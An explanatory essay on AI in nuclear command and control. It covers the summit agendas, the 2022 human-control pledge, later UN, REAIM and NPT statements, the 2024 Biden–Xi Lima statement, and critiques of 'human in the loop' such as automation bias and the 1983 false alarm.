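# Did AI in nuclear command and control belong in the international AI safety summits?

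## What the AI safety summits covered, and where AI enters nuclear command and control

The international AI safety summits are government-hosted meetings on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul followed in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, and Geneva is due to host the next in June 2027. The Bletchley meeting dealt with "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and did not cover defence. Outside the summits, several nuclear-armed states promised to keep the use of nuclear weapons under human control. Whether the summits should have taken up that subject too depends partly on where AI enters nuclear decisions and partly on what the hosts set out to discuss.

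### From the first warning to the launch order

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and carry out the order. It is usually abbreviated NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. Its designers must ensure that the weapons can always be used when the proper authority orders it and can never be used otherwise.

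Most of the public evidence concerns the United States. The retired general Jack Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), counts more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems in the Air Force alone. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, puts the whole network at more than 200 programmes in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Its report records an unclassified one-day workshop at which 30 officials, academics and analysts discussed AI in NC3.

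The first stage is detection, in which satellites and radars register a possible launch and computers filter and merge the signals. The workshop's participants said AI is already used here, mainly in early warning and signals processing. According to the federation, US commands have for years used narrow tools, each built for a single task, to process warning data and intercepted signals. Some of this is "classic" AI, which follows rules written by programmers rather than learning from examples. The report presents the use of machine learning to flag anomalies in warning data, or to pick out military hardware in satellite images, only as a possibility.

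Shanahan, by contrast, writing three months after the federation, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The federation counts rule-based software as AI in one passage, but in another it reserves the term, for NC3 purposes, mostly for systems that learn from data. Another part probably comes from Shanahan's words "directly" and "formal", since he regards indirect use as almost certain. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces. Cotton told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", with humans keeping authority. That is hard to reconcile with a complete absence of intent. The most defensible reading is that narrow software helps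 to process warning data, and that as of 2025 there was no public evidence of a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT in the American launch chain.

Once a signal arrives, analysts have to judge whether it is an attack. Workshop participants thought AI could combine sensor readings, satellite images and reports from human sources into one picture, but they were more worried about generative AI, which produces new text or images. Shanahan worries about software outside NC3. An intelligence officer might use a language model for routine analysis, the result might feed into a broader assessment, and that assessment might shape the advice a president receives, with no label showing that AI was involved. He presents this as a way errors could reach a president and gives no example of it happening. He proposes that anyone who uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options should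 have to disclose it.

Staff prepare most of a leader's options long before a crisis, as war plans, and adapt them as events unfold. AI would need a lot of data to help with this work, covering both sides' forces, geography and likely threats. The workshop's participants wanted this data to be based on fact rather than theory, which is hard to get because nuclear weapons have never been used in a war between nuclear-armed states. They placed planning, targeting and decision support (AI that informs a decision without taking it) among the higher-risk uses, and were especially wary of software that predicts how an adversary will behave. Apart from Cotton's general statement of intent, the public record contains only proposals for these uses.

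The leader then decides. Under a policy of launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, the leader may have only minutes, while other crises may allow days or weeks. Supporters of AI hope that faster analysis would leave more of that time for thought. A fear raised at the workshop was that quick analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the whole conflict. The federation points out that a government can gain time in other ways, such as changing its doctrine, and that nobody had compared these alternatives with AI.

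Finally, the command system has to authenticate the order and send it to the crews. Participants suggested that AI could help verify identities and signals, and Cotton has spoken of its value for secure communications. Automated launch also belongs to this stage. The federation notes that some analysts are pressing to delegate nuclear decisions to machines, but American policy opposes this. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

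Workshop participants saw little danger and some benefit in using AI for maintenance and logistics. AI can also affect nuclear stability without having any role in command. Shanahan argues that if one state used AI to track another's missile submarines, the second state might lose confidence that it could retaliate, and both would have more reason to strike early. Suspicion alone can do damage. Participants feared that governments would assume the worst about each other, including that a rival had connected its early warning system to an automatic launch. They noted that there is little public information about China, and that Washington and Beijing each assume the other is pursuing AI in this field.

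### Human in the loop, and the alarm of 1983

Military writers classify automated systems by the human operator's role. With a human *in* the loop, a system cannot act until a person has selected and authorised the action. With a human *on* the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out* of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. A missile force that launched automatically on an algorithm's warning would be an out-of-the-loop system. Shanahan considers that danger well understood and relatively easy to prohibit.

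These terms describe the moment of action, however, and don't cover how the person came to believe that action was necessary. A president who authorises a launch is in the loop even if every fact on the screen is wrong. This is why automation bias, the tendency to over-trust a machine's output, is a concern. The federation cites many studies in which people rate machine-generated answers above human ones, and follow a machine's directions even when they can see good reasons not to. Shanahan expects the tendency to grow under time pressure, ambiguity and stress, all of which are typical of a nuclear alert. Long reliance on automation may also erode the skills people need to catch mistakes. Operators sometimes make the opposite error and ignore sound analysis because a computer produced it. The workshop's rough test was whether people have the time and the means to check an output before they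 act on it.

A false alarm from well before modern AI shows what is at stake. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre south of Moscow, had minutes to tell his superiors what the alarm meant. He told them it was false because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and because ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

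Petrov had no power to launch anything. His job was to assess warnings, and had he passed this one on as genuine, it would have reached the human leaders who controlled the decision to launch. Nobody can know what they would have done. But a rule that covered only the launch order would not have applied to the assessment stage, where the failure arose. The episode does not show whether AI would help at that stage. A well-trained classifier might have recognised the reflections as a false alarm. It might also have failed, because AI systems often struggle when conditions differ from those in their training data, and an officer who trusted the system more than Petrov did might not have questioned it.

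### What the summits took on

The UK government set the summits' original remit in its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, published on 25 September 2023. It defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that can handle many kinds of task and that equal or surpass the most advanced models of the day. It added that "specific narrow AI" with dangerous capabilities might also deserve attention in some cases. The summit was to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as a "bad actor" using AI for a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that no longer follow human intentions. The government explicitly left wider societal risks, such as misinformation, bias and mass automation, to other forums.

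The words "military", "defence" and "nuclear" do not appear in the summit's written remit, nor in the web version that officials updated on 31 October, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The remit therefore does not support critics' claim that the UK "explicitly ruled out" military uses, though a minister may have been more explicit in a speech or an interview. The Labour MP Darren Jones had predicted in August 2023, in UKTN's *UK summit is first step on long road to global AI safety* (2023), that military questions would be off the agenda if China attended.

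In practice the silence had much the same effect as an exclusion, because the government wrote of combating misuse "by non-state actors", which does not cover a government that installs AI in its own warning system. The remit could still have included the subject. The same document describes AI safety as the prevention of harms, deliberate or accidental, to anyone from individuals to whole nations. A warning system that mistook clouds for missiles would fit that description, and the clause on narrow AI would have covered the software.

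The background papers came closer. *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the summit, argues that loss of control could become catastrophic only if AI systems had some control over "military or financial systems". It also lists automation bias among the reasons people might hand over too many decisions. A companion UK government paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), has almost the same sentence about loss of control, with "weapons" in place of "military". Neither paper was a statement of government policy, and neither discusses nuclear forces in these passages.

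On 1 November the delegates met in eight roundtables. The chairs' summaries, published in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), do not mention nuclear weapons or the military. The session on misuse dealt with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons in the hands of "less sophisticated bad actors". The session on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, came closest to the subject. Its summary says "There are decisions that should not be handed to an AI system". Nuclear launch is the obvious candidate, but the summary does not name any decisions. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the delegates resolved to define a set of such decisions, but the summary records only the need to work out how society can avoid overreliance.

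The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) also does not mention nuclear command and control. Its signatories said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI amplifying risks such as disinformation. Even so, the 28 countries that signed alongside the European Union include China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, four of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Russia, the fifth, did not sign. India and Israel, which have nuclear arsenals outside the treaty, did.

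National security did come up at Bletchley, but the worry was that a terrorist or hacker might exploit a commercial product. Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, explained this to MPs a week later in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group of "like-minded" countries, without China, agreed with nine AI companies that governments would test new models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford also told the committee that the declaration "is not a treaty" and created no formal obligations.

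Seoul hosted two AI summits in 2024, so writers who refer to "the Seoul summit" may mean either. The AI Seoul Summit of 21–22 May was part of the series that began at Bletchley, while the September meeting was part of a separate series on military AI, known as REAIM.

The May summit produced three texts, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces. None of them mentions nuclear weapons or military uses. The ministers' statement does describe the severe risk that a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in obtaining or using chemical or biological arms. In the same paragraph the ministers cited UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. This is the closest the Bletchley and Seoul declarations come to nuclear command and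 control, and it concerns terrorists acquiring weapons rather than how governments control the nuclear weapons they already have. Ministers also wrote of managing the risks of "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which on its ordinary meaning excludes classified military systems. China, which had signed at Bletchley, is not among the signatories of any of the three texts. A month later a commentator at Defense Priorities, an American think tank, complained that the participants had ignored military AI, "the elephant in the room".

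Britain had no control over the agenda after Bletchley. When an MP asked whether the later summits would keep to safety, Clifford replied that it would be "for the hosts", though both hosts had accepted the idea of a safety summit. France renamed its meeting the AI Action Summit and widened it to innovation and economic opportunity. Discussions of risk were "not so much deprioritised as excised", according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by RUSI, a London defence institute, and presentations on emerging security threats took place in hotels around the city. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the Paris statement. A British government spokesperson, quoted in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, objected that it did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", but the reported objection did not specify which questions. India named its 2026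 meeting the AI Impact Summit.

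## The US-UK-France commitment of 2022 and how far it spread

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a commitment on human control of nuclear weapons in August 2022, fifteen months before they attended the Bletchley summit. It appeared in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for that month's NPT review conference. The treaty's members hold these month-long meetings every few years to take stock. The three governments undertook to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Later pledges mostly repeat this sentence, shorten it or change a few words, and the changes affect what the pledge covers.

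### What the three governments promised

Neither the sentence nor the rest of the paper mentions AI. The sentence would rule out any automatic trigger, whether or not it used AI. It opens with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", so the three governments were describing what they said they already did, and none of them had to change anything to comply.

"Human control and involvement" sets two conditions, but the paper defines neither term. Control ordinarily means the power to decide something or to stop it, whereas a person can be involved merely by being present. The commitment applies to "all actions critical", and each government is left to decide which actions count. Presumably this excludes software that schedules maintenance and includes software that judges whether a radar return is a missile, though a government could argue that the latter is only one input among several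 and therefore not critical.

"Informing" is the most ambitious word in the pledge because it extends human involvement beyond the launch order to the warnings, assessments and advice that reach a leader beforehand, the stage at which the Soviet alarm of 1983 went wrong. Machines can still do that work, because an analyst who passes on a classifier's result without questioning it is still involved. "Executing" covers everything after the decision, from authenticating the order to firing the weapon, and so excludes an automatic launch. "Sovereign" means that the decision belongs to each state alone. "Employment" is the military term for use, so the pledge doesn't cover non-nuclear systems, such as submarine-tracking software, that could unsettle the nuclear balance.

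In a neighbouring clause, the three states promise procedures that give leaders enough time to think in a crisis. In the SIPRI paper *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) argue that the two clauses together imply some self-restraint in adopting AI for nuclear command. SIPRI is a peace research institute in Stockholm.

The pledge is a political statement made in a working paper, which sets out its sponsors' position and binds nobody. The three governments attached no inspection, reporting duty or penalty to it. They did ask elsewhere in the paper for "reciprocal and verifiable" arms control treaties, and they offered to help identify measures that the whole conference could endorse. But the conference ended without an agreed document after Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia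 nuclear plant, as Flatoff and Kimball recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

The idea was older than the joint paper. In January 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022, the British government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and encouraged other nuclear states to do the same. The Arms Control Association's fact sheet *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes both texts. The British pledge mentions AI and allows for its use. It also places control with politicians, but it covers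 only the weapons and not the information that leads up to a decision. The joint paper, which followed two months later, covers that information but doesn't mention AI.

### From the posture review to the REAIM Blueprint

The Biden administration adapted the sentence for its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a statement of American nuclear policy. Like the joint paper, the new version covered informing decisions as well as executing them, and it added decisions to "terminate" nuclear use. It also replaced "control and involvement" with a human "in the loop". That phrase is more familiar but fits less well, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition concerns the choice of targets. Its meaning is clear enough for a missile launch, but much less clear for an officer who reads merged sensor data and does not authorise anything.

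The United States then tried to extend the pledge to other countries. On 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the State Department announced a Political Declaration on military AI, a set of non-binding guidelines for other states to endorse. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists the 2022 sentence, now beginning "States should", as the second guideline. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it "a cardinal proposal".

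The declaration no longer included the nuclear commitment by November 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first 32 endorsements in London on 1 November, the day the Bletchley summit opened. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the final text with a commentary. None of the declaration's ten measures, lettered A to J, mentions nuclear weapons. Some would still apply to nuclear systems, because the declaration is meant to cover every military domain. Under measure C, senior officials should oversee "high-consequence applications", and under measure G, training should reduce automation bias. But a government could endorse all ten without promising anything specific about nuclear use.

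American officials explained the change at the State Department's launch event on 13 November. According to Su and colleagues, they said consultations with allies had suggested that AI in nuclear forces needed "much more discussion". Su and colleagues do not name the allies. Britain and France had signed the same words a year earlier, so the doubts probably came from other governments, or concerned turning three states' own pledge into a standard for everyone. Either way, the United States could not get the clause into a voluntary text among friendly states in the same month as the Bletchley summit. CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* (2023), a magazine article on the Washington think tank's website, describes the military declaration as progress that the Bletchley participants made "more quietly". By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

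The United States also urged China and Russia to match the 2022 pledge, and one US official did so publicly in May 2024. Progress was limited, although Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that November that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the second REAIM summit in Seoul in September 2024, describes human control as "especially crucial" for nuclear weapons and then repeats the 2022 sentence. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that 60 of the 100 countries present endorsed the Blueprint, and described the text as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control". That description is stronger than the actual wording, which allows AI to help. China attended but did not endorse the Blueprint. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and Pakistan did. The other endorsers have no nuclear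 weapons, so they were asking other states to keep human control.

Congress wrote its own version into section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. A later president cannot simply withdraw a statute, as he could a posture review. But the section requires "positive human actions" only in executing a president's decisions, while the commitment to human involvement in the posture review also covered informing them.

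### The UN vote and the conferences of 2026

Most UN members later tried to turn the pledge into a general demand. On 1 December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands that states maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI, until they have eliminated all nuclear weapons. It also urges the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming this principle.

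No nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly resolution. France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which sponsored the 2022 pledge, voted against it, as did Russia, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, sets out their reasons. The three Western governments objected that the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought it was too early to take the matter to the General Assembly, since the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. Pakistan wanted the resolution to address risks beyond command systems, and complained that it overlooked differences in how nuclear states run those systems and what they disclose.

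The American vote also had a broader motive. On a companion resolution about military AI in general, the US delegation warned of "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. RSIS suspects that the nuclear states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations. The wording may also help explain why the three governments that pledged human control in 2022 would not accept the nuclear resolution. Their pledge covers "critical" actions, as each government understands them, whereas the resolution covers whole command systems and ties its demand for human control to disarmament.

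REAIM also retreated on nuclear weapons. Pathways to Action, issued at its third summit in the Spanish city of A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, does not contain the word "nuclear". The nearest provision is that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". This addresses the advice a commander receives more directly than the Blueprint's nuclear sentence did. But it applies to all military AI and makes the degree of human involvement depend on the context, so it sets no minimum for nuclear decisions.

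Support also fell, with 40 of the 85 attending states having endorsed the document by late February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 45 endorsers, including France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan but not the United States, China, Russia or India. Some delegates said tension between Washington and its European allies had made states reluctant to sign, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026).

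RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. That could explain why they would resist a legally binding agreement, which REAIM's own expert commission recommended in September 2025. It is a weaker explanation for dropping a non-binding sentence that France, the United Kingdom and Pakistan had endorsed in 2024. But Pathways to Action expressly builds on the Blueprint, so the states that endorsed the earlier wording have not withdrawn it.

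India made its own statement that month, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". India also hosted February's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, but Misri gave the assurance in a disarmament forum.

The next NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. In its national report, the Trump administration promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases", for informing the president's decisions as well as executing them. This confirmed that the American pledge had outlasted the Biden administration, and it again covered informing decisions, which Congress had left out. France recalled the 2022 commitment in its report's section on control over nuclear weapons. Russia's report, in an unofficial machine translation, gives human involvement and judgement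 "a decisive role" in nuclear matters, under strict oversight by the country's leadership.

Even so, the conference agreed nothing on AI. Earlier drafts of its outcome document included language on AI in nuclear command, but the last one did not. *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026), which compares the final two versions paragraph by paragraph, reports that only Russia had opposed the language. Russia had thus resisted a common text on a principle that it affirmed in its own report. This was consistent with its position in December 2024, when it called human control "an important constraint" on military AI but opposed using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not clearly define them.

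The conference failed to adopt a final document even after the AI language was dropped. Its president, Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward because he could see there was no consensus. Flatoff and Kimball report that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, also write that people quickly settled on the Iran paragraph as the reason. So AI did not cause the collapse, and a successful conference would have adopted a text that didn't mention it. Flatoff and Kimball found that all five nuclear-weapon states, not just Russia, worked together to remove specific commitments on their arsenals from the draft. The treaty's members will not hold another review conference until 2031.

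### Seven states, no shared definition

The Arms Control Association counts seven nuclear-armed states that have affirmed human control in some form, though they do not all promise the same thing. They are the five recognised by the NPT, plus India and Pakistan. The association records no such statement from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Text | What humans are to control | Covers the information behind a decision? |
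|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National report, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Joint working paper, 2022 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| France | Joint working paper, 2022, recalled in 2026 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions | Yes |
| Pakistan | REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Critical actions in informing and executing decisions | Yes |
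| China | Arms control white paper, 2025 | "All relevant weapons systems" | Not stated |
| India | Conference on Disarmament, 2026 | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Not stated |
| Russia | National report, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Not stated |

All seven statements would be hard to reconcile with letting a machine make the launch decision. Only four also cover assessing whether an attack is under way, and those four use undefined terms. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that states had yet to specify which actions must stay under human oversight. One government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, while another may take it to mean a human on the loop. Governments also define nuclear command differently. The American definition includes warning, planning and force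 management, while in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems.

As of July 2026, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice. A state could truthfully claim to be keeping humans involved whether it required its officers to check the raw sensor data before reporting an attack or gave them thirty seconds to approve a machine's conclusion. Other states could not tell from its pledge which arrangement it had chosen.

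## The Biden–Xi statement of 2024 and what followed

The 2022 commitment came from three allies. China, a rival of theirs, accepted part of it on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China had supported human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the United Nations in 2021 (SIPRI, 2026), but *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (NHPR, 2024) reported that it had not made this statement about nuclear weapons before. The Lima statement is narrower than the 2022 commitment because it does not cover the information a leader relies on to make that decision.

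### From Woodside to Lima

The Biden administration had hoped for more. Deccan Herald reported that in a 2023 speech Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, proposed a global accord to stop AI programs from authorising the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the loop. When Biden and Xi then met at Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, American officials tried to reach an understanding with China, or at least to open formal talks, but got neither. Biden's aides said only that Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

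Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons. The two governments had hardly discussed military AI directly. Washington had already made the promise on its own in 2022, so it was offering China nothing new. There may also have been "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it.

The Woodside summit led to expert talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. In its summary, the White House (2024) said that the American side had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese summary, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, records a protest against American technology restrictions. Neither summary mentions nuclear weapons or lists a defence ministry among the participants. The American officials came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce, and the Chinese mostly from civilian ministries and regulators, along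 with the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The subject apparently came up anyway. In June Tarun Chhabra, a White House official who had helped lead the American delegation, told a conference that all countries should agree to keep autonomous systems away from launch decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported him as saying that China did not agree and had rejected such limits in Geneva. The newspaper paraphrased his account of the rejection, so China may have refused the principle outright or merely declined to endorse it. At the same conference Kurt Campbell, the deputy secretary of state, said that China would not discuss limits on its growing arsenal but might be willing to talk about AI in nuclear command.

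China was slow to engage on nuclear risk in general. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reported that by June it had given no "substantive response" to three American proposals. In September it did not endorse the REAIM Blueprint. An analyst interviewed in APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* thought Beijing might fear pressure to reveal how its nuclear command works. It might also have wanted to avoid backing a mostly Western-led event, or a principle that Russia opposed. The analyst noted that China's own nuclear experts largely supported the principle.

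After leaving office, Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says the Chinese were sceptical of American risk-reduction proposals generally, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so an agreement with Washington would expose a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan has an interest in making the result look hard-won, but the failure at Woodside and the reports from Geneva fit his account.

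### The American and Chinese readouts

The two governments issued no joint document. Each published its own summary, or readout, of the meeting. The White House (2024) wrote that both men had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That sentence does not mention AI, but the one before it is about AI risk and safety, and the one after it is about the need for prudence in developing military AI. Press reports combined the subjects of nuclear control and AI, as Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) did in their headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*.

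China published two accounts of the meeting. The main one appears beside the American text in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima*. In English, its nuclear sentence has "stressed" in place of "affirmed", but both governments are on record in practically the same words. The main account omits the references to AI risks and AI safety and the sentence on military AI. All three appear in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a fuller account that a spokesperson released on 17 November.

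The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggested that China's reluctance might explain why the nuclear line came last in the main body of the Chinese readout. The line's position is weak evidence of reluctance. The readout puts all the leaders' shared understandings near the end, and the nuclear line comes last among them only because the sentence on military AI is missing. That omission is a better sign of caution, though the ministry soon corrected it.

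Sullivan briefed reporters in Lima (White House, 2024). Asked how imminent the threat was, he replied that he was not saying anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He described a long-term danger that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said. He said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the agreement forward.

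### One missile warning under both texts

A simple case shows the difference between the two promises. An AI system that monitors satellite data flags a missile launch. A second AI system uses that warning to draft several possible responses. The president chooses one, and the command system authenticates the order and sends it to the crews.

| Step | 2022: "informing and executing" decisions | 2024: "the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
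|---|---|---|
| AI flags a launch | Covered, if the action is "critical" | Not covered |
| AI drafts the options | Covered, if the action is "critical" | Not covered |
| The president chooses | Taken for granted | Covered |
| The order goes to the crews | Covered | Covered only in that a person must have made the decision |

Read literally, the 2024 Lima statement requires only that a person make the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 text assumes this and also requires people to be involved in carrying out the decision. The Lima statement would therefore allow the order to go out automatically once the president had decided. Neither text would allow the warning system to trigger a launch by itself.

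Suppose the warning is false. The president sees a launch on the screen, reads three options that all assume it is real, and picks one. This complies with the Lima statement because a human controlled the decision. Both governments could fully automate the warning and the drafting of options and still comply. The 2022 text would at least require human control and involvement in both steps.

Neither readout of the Lima statement defines "control". The statement could be read broadly to cover AI in warning systems, because a president who knows only what a machine displays arguably does not really control the decision. RSIS reads it more narrowly. It distinguishes the decision to use nuclear weapons, which the statement covers, from the use of AI inside nuclear command systems, which RSIS says both countries have been exploring.

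### Can human control be nominal?

Three weeks after the Lima meeting, Saltini and Pan (2024) argued in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that promises of human control could provide "little more than an illusion of safety". An AI system can report something that isn't there, its reasoning may be impossible to inspect, and an adversary can tamper with it. It may also work faster than people can supervise it. Having a human make the final choice doesn't remove these problems, and automation bias makes the human less likely to notice them.

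Herbert Lin of Stanford University raised a similar objection in a talk to Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asks what "in the loop" would mean if the president's only information came from "screens driven by GPT". He says the phrase clearly covers the launch decision, but asks whether it also covers the assessment of warning data or recommendations about targets. He also argues that the broader American promise of a human in the loop for "informing and executing" decisions does not ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", the standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If he is right, adding the word "informing" to the Lima statement would have widened its scope without making the human check more thorough.

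Saltini and Pan want governments to measure how safe the whole system is instead of prescribing where a human must be involved. They take the idea from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark under which a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that releases a large amount of radioactive material. Operators have some freedom in how they meet such targets. Saltini and Pan propose that the United States and China first agree that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear war, and then set a numerical limit, such as a risk of accidental launch below one in 10 million per year.

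To test a system against the limit, analysts would start with a possible failure, such as a false report of incoming missiles, and estimate the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that the AI produces a false report once every ten years, other sensors fail to correct it one time in 100, and officers miss it one time in 100. If a leader then orders a launch one time in ten, the annual risk is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a million, which is ten times the proposed limit. If the officers trust the machine so much that they miss half its errors, the risk rises to one in 20,000. Both arrangements would satisfy the Lima statement, because in each a person decides whether to launch.

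Real figures are hard to find. The multiplication also works only if each number already allows for the failures before it. The same bad data may fool other sensors and officers, for instance, and the true risk would then be higher than separate estimates suggest. Saltini and Pan accept that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational failings, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show how weak a bare promise is. But a rival would have little way of checking a figure calculated from secret systems.

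Lin's approach would be easier to adopt because each government could apply it alone. He lists six conditions that make AI less risky in nuclear work:

- The stakes are relatively low.
- Businesses already use AI for something similar.
- A person has enough time to review the output.
- The output can be compared with the facts.
- Operators can switch off the AI without losing the rest of the system.
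- Some mechanism can limit the damage from a failure.

In Lin's provisional scoring, the routine management of nuclear forces meets all six conditions, while decisions about using the weapons meet none without qualification. Monitoring for attacks falls in between. The stakes are high, but Lin thinks people have time to review the output and can usually check it against the facts. That seems optimistic about time for a country that might launch on warning, where people would have only a few minutes for the review. Lin's assessment of AI that drafts options depends largely on whether it selects targets in advance, when staff can review the results, or in real time.

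Lin also suggests giving leaders more time by banning certain weapons, including anti-satellite weapons and submarine-launched missiles that fly on low, fast trajectories. Longer warning times might make governments less eager to use AI. He points out that better AI could not fix the error if someone ran a test tape of an attack through the warning system, as happened at the American air defence command in 1979, because only information from outside the system could reveal that the attack wasn't real.

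The main reply to the critics is that leaders have strong reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that no political leader would surrender the most important decision of their life to a machine, or follow its advice against their own judgement. Authoritarian leaders would be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, a post Xi holds, can authorise a launch. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI-related proposals, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

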